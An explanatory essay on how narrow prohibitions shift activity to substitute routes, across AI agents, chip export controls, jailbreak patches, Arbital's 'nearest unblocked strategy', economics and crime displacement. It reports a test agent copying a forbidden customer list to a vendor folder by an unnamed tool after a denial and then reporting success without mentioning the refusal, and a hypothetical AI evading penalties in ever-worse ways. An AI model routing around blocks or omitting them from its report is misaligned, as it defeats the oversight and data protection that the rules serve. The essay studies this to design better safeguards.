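# Narrow Prohibitions and Substitution in AI Safety: When Blocking One Route Shifts Activity to Another

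## What a narrow prohibition is and how substitution is measured

A narrow prohibition forbids one or a few particular ways of reaching an outcome without forbidding the outcome itself. Many AI safeguards have this form. Governments bar the sale of certain chips, companies forbid listed uses of their models, engineers patch attacks they have already seen, and administrators block single commands. Whoever runs into such a rule can often get the same result another way. How much the rule achieves depends on how often that happens and how good the alternative is.

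Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, created a small example of this with an AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. The user asked the agent to put a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. Company policy forbade this, and the host (the program that runs the agent and checks its tool calls) refused the call to the tool that moves files. The refusal came with a line of ordinary troubleshooting advice, like that which developers write for broken tools. In 9 of 10 runs, gpt-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, put the list in the vendor's folder anyway, using a copying tool that neither the host's rule nor the advice had named. Its last message reported success without mentioning the refusal. When the researchers removed the advice, the model stopped in all 10 runs.

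A *route* is one way of reaching an outcome, such as the moving tool or the copying tool. The *effect* is the outcome that a restriction exists to prevent by any route, which here is a vendor getting customer data. The host's rule was a narrow prohibition because it covered one route rather than the effect itself. *Substitution* is reaching the same effect by another route after the first is blocked, as the agent did. When Lian and colleagues rewrote the rule to cover every tool that could write into the folder, the file reached the folder in none of 60 runs.

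Rules of the first sort are common because a program can match the text of a command without judgement, while recognising an effect requires working out what the command will do. In public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the same researchers found 468 rules that deny the agent some typed system command, and 437 of them match the command's opening words or a pattern in its text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different approach for the company's own coding agent, which uses a second model to assess what an action would do, whatever its wording.

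### Four settings and who is restricted in each

Export controls limit what sellers may ship abroad, and the ones discussed here cover the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the first broad US rule on these chips in October 2022. The controls bind sellers but aim to hold back foreign firms, chiefly Chinese ones. Their terms keep changing, and in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case licensing. Chinese companies could instead rent remote access to the advanced chips that nobody could sell them, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued an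 interim rule against such arrangements through data centres in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

An AI company's usage policy lists purposes for which customers may not use its models, so the restricted party here is the user. Companies enforce these policies by refusing requests and closing accounts. Sometimes the company itself chooses the substitute. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of coding agents, mentions that Anthropic by default passes flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8. A user who wants neither model can turn to another company or to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its maker's control.

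A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to withhold. When a company patches one, attackers are the restricted party. The company may train the model further or change a filter that screens inputs and outputs, and the patch can be so narrow that it blocks only a single phrasing. Attackers were already looking for a way around the safeguards, so they can be expected to look for another.

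With agents, the restriction applies to the AI itself. The agent asks to take an action and receives a policy denial, which is a message that a rule forbids the action, not that a technical fault prevented it. The agent then decides what to do next, often with no person watching. Claude Code has worked this way by default for many subscribers since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check blocks risky actions while the agent looks for another route. The search for alternatives is therefore part of the product's design, and the effect of a block depends on which alternatives the agent finds.

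### The net effect

Suppose a restriction closes a route that people used 100 times a month. Sixty of those uses move to a substitute that delivers half as much of the unwanted effect. What remains is worth 60 × 0.5 = 30 of the original uses, so the restriction has removed 70 percent of what it blocked. In general, if a share *s* of the blocked activity moves, and the substitute is worth a fraction *q* of the original, then

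net reduction = 1 − *s* × *q*

The value *q* must be measured in units of the effect the rule is meant to prevent. The unit might be computing capacity for chips and, for a jailbreak, the amount of withheld material the attacker gets. In the file-transfer case *q* is 1, because the vendor receives the whole list whether the agent moves it or copies it. With *s* at 0.9, the refusal accompanied by advice had a net effect of about 10 percent, though ten runs of one model are too few to estimate that figure precisely.

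Writers on the subject often use "substitution" loosely for any of three quantities. Frequency, *s*, is how often the blocked party switches. Completeness, *q*, is how much of the effect the switch recovers. Burden is what the switch takes in money, time or risk. It has no term in the formula and acts mostly through *s*, since some people give up when switching is too hard, but a party that badly wants the effect will switch anyway. These quantities don't always change together. Looking only at completed tasks would have missed most of the effect of the strictest security policy that Davidovich and colleagues imposed on coding agents. Under that policy, xAI's Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 percentage points of its success rate, while its spending per task rose by 167 percent.

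As *q* approaches 1, the substitute's lower quality offers less and less protection. With *s* at 0.6, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the net reduction from 70 to 46 percent. At *q* = 1 it is 40 percent, the share of activity that did not move. If everyone moves to a perfect substitute, the restriction prevents nothing. A restriction can also do harm, because *q* can exceed 1. With *s* at 0.6 and a substitute twice as harmful as the original, the formula gives a net reduction of minus 20 percent. Anthropic describes an incident in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. A technical fault, not a rule, had closed the first route, but a ban could push an agent the same way.

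The value of *q* also changes over time. An open-weight model that is a poor replacement for a withheld one this year may have a much better successor next year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of releasing AI systems openly, argues that chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Any single estimate of the net effect should therefore specify the date it applies to.

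Restrictions can also reduce activity on routes they never touched. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, their word for crime that moves elsewhere after prevention. To allow for it, add a term *d*, the fall in unwanted activity on other routes as a share of the activity blocked:

net reduction = 1 − *s* × *q* + *d*

If the restriction in the first example also ends 20 equally harmful uses on routes it did not name, it prevents a net 90 uses for every 100 it blocks. If it ends more than 30 such uses, it prevents more than it blocks. Something like this happened when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checking system in Claude Code. Anthropic strengthened the system against one set of attacks, and Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened system caught about half of the attacks in the separate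 set that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

Only a fall in *unwanted* activity counts towards *d*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI models, describes a US letter that required Anthropic to hold a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for all of them. The restriction therefore reached well beyond its terms, and much of the activity it stopped was ordinary use that nobody had set out to prevent.

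### When substitution counts as failure

It is much easier to show that substitution happened than that a restriction failed. One smuggled chip or rephrased jailbreak proves substitution, but failure requires that *s* × *q* be large. *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, a Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide for crime analysts, cites a Dutch review of 55 studies to answer the long-standing objection that preventing crime in one place only moves it to another. The evaluators found no displacement in 22 of the studies. In the other 33 they found some, but never as much as the crime the measure had prevented. According to the guide, people who do switch tend to pick the option most like the one they lost, because it is the easiest change to make. AI systems and chip buyers may not behave the way criminals do, but the same calculation applies to them.

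A restriction can also fail without any substitution. In the file-transfer experiment, a newer small model, gpt-5.4-nano, had 20 runs under the rule that covered only the moving tool. In 15 of them it went straight to the copying tool, and the file reached the vendor's folder every time. The model never received the refusal in those runs, so the refusal cannot have diverted it. In the 5 runs where it did receive the refusal, it never placed the file. Counting files in the folder would correctly show that the rule failed in three quarters of runs, but the rate of substitution *after a denial* was zero out of five.

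### The missing comparison

Behind this lies a problem that affects nearly all the evidence. Both *s* and the net effect compare what happened with what would have happened without the restriction, and nobody observes the second. Criminologists get at it with a comparison area, a similar place where the police changed nothing. The Center's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* includes one for the "total net effect", the number of crimes prevented once displacement and diffusion are both in the count:

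total net effect = [R_b × (C_a/C_b) − R_a] + [D_b × (C_a/C_b) − D_a]

R is the number of crimes in the area the police targeted, D the number in the area around it, and C the number in a comparison area where no measure was taken, each before (b) and after (a) the measure. In an invented example, crimes in the target area fall from 100 to 40, those around it rise from 50 to 65, and those in the comparison area stay at 200. The first bracket gives 60 crimes prevented and the second gives 15 displaced, for a net total of 45. That is 75 percent of the crimes prevented in the target area, the same as 1 − *s* × *q* with *s* at 0.25 and *q* at 1. If crimes in the comparison area instead fall from 200 to 180, a sign that crime was dropping anyway, and the other counts are unchanged, the total shrinks to 30, a third less than before.

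Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, add that displacement can be attributed to a measure only if crime fell in the target area. The Center's guide gives an example of people skipping such checks. In the mid-1980s, police in Newport News, Virginia, shut down a street-corner marijuana market, and some officials said that the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. Other officers looked more closely and found that the dealers on the second corner sold heroin, that none of them came from the marijuana market, and that their trade was older than the one the police had closed.

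How hard it is to measure substitution depends on the setting. Agents allow the cleanest comparisons because experimenters can run them through the same task with and without a rule, as often as they like. A company that closes an account seldom learns where the user went. After a patch, testers can count the attacks they tried, but not the ones that discouraged attackers never attempted. Substitution is hardest to measure for chips, because no one can observe what China would have done without controls after 2022, and even the actual flow of computing power is partly hidden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the controls: that someone can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from getting equivalent power through cloud services or by pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves don't provide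 any of these abilities.

### Substitution that is harmless or wanted

Rule-makers hope for some kinds of switching. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it and finds the scanning service down. It can use another scanner and then upload the file, or it can upload the file without an equivalent check. The user gets the upload either way, but only the first option keeps the protection. In the formula, a permitted alternative that avoids the unwanted effect has a *q* of zero, so the net reduction would still be 100 percent even if every blocked agent switched to it. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it instructs Claude Code, after a block, to "find a safer path, don't try to route around the block".

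Whether a switch counts as a breach also depends on why the first route was blocked. If the tool for moving files had broken down and no policy prohibited the transfer, copying the customer list would have been helpful. Lian and colleagues therefore score the same switch as a success after a fault and as a breach after a denial.

When a policy blocks one action, there is often a permitted alternative. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated customer service, agents still completed the task in 52 of 68 airline trials and 108 of 131 retail trials in which the system had denied at least one action. The most common denials were for a missing check or customer confirmation, which an agent can often fix by going back and completing that step. Davidovich and colleagues reviewed all 89 tasks in a standard coding benchmark under their strictest policy. The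 benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, the researchers could write a different solution that obeyed the policy, though an agent would not necessarily find it. For the remaining 7, the policy ruled out something the task required.

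## Why a blocked search settles on a similar option

When a system picks actions for their results and a rule blocks its first choice, it has a reason to try a similar action, because that action probably shares whatever made the first choice attractive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, named this pattern on Arbital, a website that explains technical subjects. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on that site, describes designers who penalise one bad behaviour and find that the AI's next-best plan is almost the same behaviour, altered just enough to escape the penalty.

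The page describes a hypothetical AI whose programmers give it the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When the programmers add computing power, the AI becomes able to think of more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and attach a large penalty to any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the legal schedules, and it considers inventing a new one. They manage to define and penalise forcible drugging by the AI in general, so it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin voluntarily. Once the programmers have penalised that as well, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved.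 Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it comes up with the idea of altering human brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

In round *i*, the AI maximises a function *U*ᵢ, and its best available option, *X*ᵢ, is bad. The programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which gives a new function *U*ᵢ₊₁, and the AI's behaviour becomes acceptable. Then its range of options widens, and the new best option, *X*ᵢ₊₁, is nearly the same as *X*ᵢ, changed just enough to avoid *P*ᵢ. Every patch in this scenario works when the programmers install it, so a developer who judges patches by whether today's system has stopped misbehaving will approve of them. Arbital therefore counts the pattern as a reason to worry about short-term incentives in AI development.

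### When the argument applies

Arbital lists three preconditions for this kind of substitution. First, the system must be searching for something, so that when a rule removes *X*, the search can find an *X′* that serves the same goal. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe every option similar to *X*. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none of them plays like the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they value. Chess is rich, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting its definition of a good result. A bad early chess program might still substitute one move for another. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board and its programmers forbade that, it might start moving the queen to the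 left edge.

Lian and colleagues' file-transfer test was more like noughts and crosses than like the heroin story, because the researchers could list every tool able to write into the vendor's folder, which few rule-makers can do outside a test.

The third precondition matters most, because anyone who could say exactly what they wanted to prevent would need only one rule. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which is a single word to an English speaker but picks out a set of molecules with an extremely irregular shape. "Do this, but not in some weird, worthless way" seems like a simple request to people because their own minds have already done the simplifying. A designer who supplies a few labelled examples conveys only a few points of that irregular shape.

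Arbital's best real-world evidence is that people often respond to a new law by doing whatever barely complies with its letter. A commenter on a later post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, points to an old case in software. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, devised strategies for a naval wargame. When the game's rules changed, Eurisko several times found a strategy close to the one it could no longer use.

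### Christiano's reply

In the comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with nearly all of this but doubted that it mattered much. He thought no one was likely to build a system of the form "maximise X, but rule out some bad solutions with the penalty Y", because the design "looks totally doomed" for many reasons. He argued that if you can't define what you want, you have to build something that doesn't maximise an explicit definition, so he read the problem as an argument against one family of designs. Other AI researchers who dismiss the problem, he suggested, may not expect advanced AI to be built around an explicit goal.

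Yudkowsky answered that the disagreement was probably about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. Christiano had hopes for what he called approval agents, which choose the actions an overseer would rate highly. Yudkowsky bet that these too would turn out to be maximisers once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

Christiano has so far been right about the form of the software. Developers train today's agents on examples and feedback, and don't write a happiness function into them. But companies now add "do the task, except by Y" from outside the model, through deny rules and usage policies. Whether the model then behaves like a maximiser has to be tested. In the file-transfer test, a pure maximiser of task completion would have used the copying tool in every run, but gpt-4o-mini used it only when the refusal came with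 troubleshooting advice.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes keeping specific prohibitions, or patches, and having the AI learn from them. In its example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and the list of prohibitions grows. The post suggests that the robot treat this list as evidence of a general rule, presumably to leave vases alone. The author hoped that enough such examples would let an AI infer very different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children.

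Commenters disagreed about whether this would happen naturally. One argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with exceptions for colour. Another replied that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, for example, "get the button pressed" fits the data very well. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post, without giving reasons there. A prohibition spreads to neighbouring routes if the general rule is easier to learn than the narrow one, and stays narrow otherwise.

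### How much the second-best route is worth

None of this says how good the next option will be. A simple model gives a first answer. Suppose an actor has *n* routes to an effect, and the value of each route to the actor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. On average the *n* values cut the interval from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal pieces. The best route then has an expected value of *n*/(*n* + 1), the second-best (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), and the expected gap between them is

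1/(*n* + 1)

With 4 routes, the best is worth 0.8 and the next best 0.6, so an actor blocked from the best one loses 0.2. With 99 routes, the two are worth 0.99 and 0.98, and the actor loses 0.01. Blocking the best *k* of *n* routes reduces the actor's best available value by *k*/(*n* + 1), so blocking the ten best of 99 reduces it by only 0.1.

If harm is proportional to the actor's benefit, as it roughly is when an attacker wants the material a safeguard withholds, these numbers also equal *q*, the fraction of the effect that the substitute delivers. *q* is 0.75 with 4 routes and 0.99 with 99. Harm depends less on benefit when it is a side effect. An agent that only wants to finish its task may find a second route that is just as useful but harmless.

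The result depends heavily on every value having the same ceiling. Suppose instead that the values follow an exponential distribution, in which most are small, a few are large and there is no upper limit. Values above a given level then exceed it by the same amount on average, whatever the level. The best route therefore exceeds the second-best by 1 on average, in units where the average route is worth 1, whether there are 4 routes or 4,000. Blocking the best route lowers the value of the best one remaining by that amount. Blocking the next lowers it by a further 1/2 on average, and the one after that by 1/3. Blocking a single outstanding route can therefore be worthwhile even when there are many others.

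The loss still shrinks relative to the best route's value, though. The expected value of the best route rises from about 2.1 with 4 routes to 5.2 with 99, so a loss of 1 falls from about half of that value to about a fifth.

Economists have studied the same gap because it determines prices. A firm whose product suits a customer best can charge a margin roughly equal to its lead over the runner-up. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, calculated how this lead changes as firms enter the market. If the values customers place on products follow a bell curve, which arises when many small independent influences add up, the lead shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/√(ln *n*), where *n* is the number of firms. Going from 10 firms to 1,000 only about halves the margin, and a million firms still leave about a third of it. With distributions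 that produce occasional enormous values, such as the Pareto distribution, the lead grows as more firms enter.

| How route values are distributed | Gap between best and second-best, 4 routes | Same gap, 99 routes | Second-best as share of best, 4 routes | Same share, 99 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 75% | 99% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 52% | 81% |
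| Pareto, tail exponent 2 | 1.83 | 8.83 | 50% | 50% |

The shares compare expected values. In the Pareto row, the second-best route is worth half as much as the best one, regardless of the number of routes, so a narrow prohibition would halve the effect even if everyone switched. Which row fits a given safeguard depends on the facts. Rewordings of a request probably resemble the top row, because there are very many of them and none can give more than the full answer. A component that one manufacturer makes far better than anyone else belongs nearer the bottom.

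The model doesn't capture Yudkowsky's point that the next option is *similar* to the blocked one. Because the model's values are independent, the runner-up is close in value but might be quite different in kind. Real routes come in clusters. Moving a file and copying it are worth almost the same to an agent because they do almost the same thing, and a search that starts from the blocked option will often find its neighbours first. This makes a ban on a single route weaker than the table suggests. The whole cluster is a better target for a rule, because removing it may leave only much poorer options.

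### Listing what is allowed

Arbital recommends limiting an AI to "conservative categories" of strategies that people have actively approved (an *allowlist*), instead of permitting everything conceivable except a *blocklist* of bad cases. The uniform model shows why the difference grows with capability. Blocking ten of 19 routes lowers the value an actor can get by half of the maximum. If the actor becomes able to think of 999 routes and the blocklist stays the same, the reduction is at most 1% of the maximum, whereas an allowlist of ten routes would still limit the actor to those ten.

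However, a short allowlist isn't necessarily safe. Nine routes chosen at random would be expected to include one worth 0.9. The protection comes from checking what each permitted route can be used for, and a single broad permission, such as permission to run any program, can make most of the forbidden options available again. An allowlist also blocks harmless methods that nobody thought to approve, which inconveniences ordinary users to a degree that depends on the task.

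### Switching costs and time

So far the actor has moved to the next route for nothing. Suppose that switching has a one-off cost *c*, that each use of the substitute is worth *v* more than doing without, and that the actor expects to use it *m* times. Switching then pays if

*m* × *v* > *c*

With *v* at 0.98 and *c* at 10, someone who wants the effect twice will give up, but someone who wants it a hundred times will switch. A narrow prohibition can therefore work well against casual users, even when a near-perfect substitute exists, but barely affect the heaviest users. If those few users cause most of the harm, counting the people who gave up will overstate how well the rule works.

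When competition authorities assess mergers, they estimate something close to the share who switch. They use the *diversion ratio*, which *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2018) describes as the fraction of consumers who leave one product for a particular alternative after a price increase. Adding up the ratios for all the alternatives gives *s*, the share that moves. Researchers can also ask people what they would choose second, which is nearer to what happens under a ban. In a field experiment, Conlon and Mortimer removed six top-selling products from vending machines, singly or in pairs, and found significant diversion to the products that remained. Snack machines are a very favourable setting for substitution, because the buyer is already there with money and can see the other options.

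Economists measure how easily producers can swap one input for another with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the mix of inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like a car body and its wheels. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, calculate that a 20 percent cut in Germany's gas supply would reduce output by 20 percent at an elasticity of zero, but by only 2.7 percent at an elasticity of just 0.05.

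Germany then went through something like the experiment when Russia, which had supplied 55 percent of its gas, cut deliveries in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Importers found other suppliers, industry used 26 percent less gas, and households used 17 percent less. Output in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent, but the whole economy shrank by only 0.4 percent in one quarter and 0.1 percent in the next. Some forecasters had predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. Moll and colleagues had publicly forecast a loss of 1 to 3 percent, so they are partly defending their own prediction. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe what German output would have been if the gas had kept flowing. But if the cutoff had caused a 12 percent loss, the economy would otherwise have grown by roughly 12 percent, which no one believes.

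The small loss depends on gas being a small part of what the economy spends. A standard production formula with an elasticity of 0.05 reproduces the 2.7 percent loss if gas makes up 1 percent of costs. If gas made up half, the same cut would reduce output by about 17 percent. Restricting an input that dominates the budget, as computing power does in training a large AI model, should therefore have a larger effect than the German case suggests.

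Actors also adapt more when they have more time. A firm stuck with last year's equipment and contracts can change only a little at once. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, prove a general version of this for an actor that starts from its best choice and, when circumstances change, pays a cost to move to a new option. Its long-run response is at least as large as its short-run response, and in the same direction. The only assumption about the cost is that a smaller adjustment never costs more than a larger one, so the result covers both a lump-sum fee and costs that rise with every step. The result also requires that the different changes an actor makes reinforce one another.

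Trade data suggest how long substitution can take. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) used changes in tariffs to estimate how strongly trade responds to them. The elasticity was −0.76 in the short run and about −2 in the long run, a level it took 7 to 10 years to reach. An early evaluation would have captured little more than a third of the eventual response. The figures don't carry over directly to export bans, which remove a seller rather than raise a price, but an assessment of chip controls in their first year would probably be too favourable for the same reason. A software agent has no factories to rebuild and can try another tool within seconds, so most of its adaptation should show up in a single run.

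### Why some people give up

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing argues in its guide that even professional bank robbers don't need a fixed income from robbery and, like anyone else, can put up with earning less when the work gets harder. The belief that blocked activity always moves elsewhere assumes instead that the actor must achieve the effect, whatever it takes.

In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) assumed that offenders choose rationally, weighing what a crime offers against its effort and risk. They introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. Two crimes that bring in the same money may require different skill, nerve or equipment, and someone suited to one may have no interest in the other. On this account, an offender who is blocked from one crime moves to another only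 if its properties are similar enough, and otherwise stops.

Familiarity also affects which option an actor turns to next. The criminologist John Eck proposed in 1993 that offenders become less likely to take an opportunity the further it is from the places they know. Looking for a new target takes effort, may turn up nothing, and brings risks that are harder to judge. In the order-statistics model, the actor knew the value of all *n* routes in advance. An actor who knows only five of them effectively has five routes, and so loses more when a rule removes the best one.

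This qualifies Yudkowsky's argument more than it contradicts it. Under both accounts, those who switch should choose something close to what they lost. The accounts differ on how many will switch, because the AI in the happiness story doesn't tire, worry about getting caught or gain anything by stopping.

### Predictions

The theory predicts that substitution should be high where the blocked route has many similar alternatives that the actor already knows and can easily reach, and where the actor badly wants the effect. An experimenter can vary these factors one at a time with agents. If the rule stays the same, giving an agent more tools that could do the forbidden job should raise the rate of substitution, and removing them should lower it. If the rate doesn't change, the agent isn't searching in the way the theory assumes. In the file-transfer runs, the troubleshooting advice gave gpt-4o-mini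 no new tool and seems to have worked by encouraging it to keep trying, which is a hint that motivation can matter more than opportunity.

A patch that blocks one phrasing of a request should barely slow people determined to get the withheld material, because they can keep rewording the request. Closing accounts should drive off a larger share of casual users than of people who depend on the service. Substitution should be low where the blocked route is scarce or hard to copy, as with a chip that rival manufacturers can't match. It should rise over the years as those manufacturers catch up and buyers redesign their systems around the chips they can get.

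Rule-makers can try to predict where activity will shift before a ban takes effect. The policing guide advises planners to work out which changes would be easiest for offenders, cover the obvious ones in the plan, and monitor any they cannot cover. If the activity later shifts to a route that nobody thought was easy, either the planners misjudged how hard it was to switch or the actors wanted the effect more than expected.

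## What evaluations of older bans found

Criminologists have tested for displacement many times. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than trying to reform the offender. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had information on displacement or diffusion of benefits, yielding 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent.

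The first figure means that *some* crime seemed to move elsewhere in about a quarter of the observations, not that a quarter of crime moved. If 30 percent of the prevented crimes reappeared elsewhere in each of those observations, and none did in the others, *s* would average about 8 percent across the whole set.

For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers had enough data to compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime the measure had prevented. They used the *weighted displacement quotient*, which divides the change in the surrounding area by the change in the target area, after adjusting both for the trend in a comparison area. If crimes in the target area fall by 60, those around it rise by 15 and those in the comparison area stay the same, the quotient is −0.25. A positive value indicates diffusion, and a value below −1 means the measure moved more crime than it prevented.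 In the 13 studies, displacement tended to be smaller than the gains, so the measures reduced crime overall.

The counts are rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to show confidently whether displacement occurred. Most of the evaluations also gave no way to compare displacement with the gains.

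Guerette's 2009 guide for police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, groups 572 of the observations by what the offender might have changed.

| What changes | Observations | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the observations about place. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. The reassuring overall result therefore depends heavily on studies of whether crime moved to nearby places. Someone who rewords a request to a chatbot, or an agent that calls a different tool, is changing method. Only 49 observations concern method, and few of those evaluations could reliably detect a change in it.

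### Buffer areas and what they miss

Evaluators look for displaced crime in a *buffer* around the target area, and choose a comparison area too far away for the measure to affect. The size of the buffer affects whether they can detect displacement. Ten displaced burglaries raise the count by 20 percent in a buffer that used to have 50, but by only 2 percent in one that had 500, where evaluators couldn't distinguish them from ordinary variation. But a small buffer misses offenders who travel further. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because an experimenter can randomly choose which areas get extra patrols, but the buffers have to be around those areas.

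Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, pooled 16 studies of policing concentrated on particular places. Crime and disorder fell significantly in the target areas. The change in the surrounding areas was not statistically significant, though it leaned towards diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in crime there too. A later review of interventions in medium-sized and large areas covered 43 quasi-experimental studies, which compare areas without assigning them at random, and pooled the 20 with suitable data. Crime again fell, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. Neither result rules out modest displacement, but if most of the prevented crime had moved to surrounding areas, the reviewers would probably have seen it.

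Measuring crime in a buffer zone can't detect burglars who stay in the target area and change their method. After one scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars began coming in through the front more often. This change took a while to appear, so an early evaluation would have missed it. Crime in the area still fell substantially, which shows that a measure can succeed even when offenders adapt to it.

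### OxyContin and heroin

The best-known case of strong substitution comes from medicine. OxyContin is Purdue Pharma's slow-release painkiller, and each pill contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone. People who crushed the pills got the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. This blocked one way of getting high from one brand of pill and did not affect its medical use. Heroin offered a similar high, and in many places it was cheap and easy to find.

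*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used monthly records to estimate when the trend in heroin deaths changed. The most likely month was September 2010, right after the reformulated pills arrived. Heroin death rates then quadrupled in four years. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, but consumption of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks did not begin to fall at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

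Evans and colleagues also sorted the states into four groups by whether heroin deaths and oxycodone consumption had been above or below the median before the change. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most where both measures had been high, which is where many people lost a supply and heroin was easiest to get.

Deaths from heroin and other opioids combined didn't fall. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death had replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Measured in deaths, *s* × *q* was about 1, so the net reduction was about zero.

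Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, questioned 153 people from drug treatment programmes who had misused the original pills. Fifty-one said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and another 51 had kept misusing it. Forty-six had never used it enough for the reformulation to matter, and only 5 had stopped taking drugs to get high. Of the 37 switchers whose answers the researchers could classify, 26 named heroin. So about half of those the reformulation could have affected moved to another drug. The death figures are compatible with this if heroin was deadlier than the pills it replaced, which would put *q* above 1. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up without needing treatment, so it probably understates how many people stopped.

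The outcome got worse over time. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, compared states where many people had misused OxyContin before 2010 with states where few had, following them through 2017 and adjusting for painkiller misuse in general. They estimated that the reformulation led to 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 in a state where earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation higher. Most of the increase involved synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, which began to spread in 2013.

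Powell and Pacula think this happened because people who moved to street drugs enlarged the illegal market, and its suppliers then started mixing in a cheaper and much more potent product. Guerette's guide calls a shift that makes matters worse "malign" displacement. Powell and Pacula also found no sign that the new pill reduced the number of new addictions, though many had expected at least that benefit. First-time admissions to heroin treatment rose more in the states most exposed to the change.

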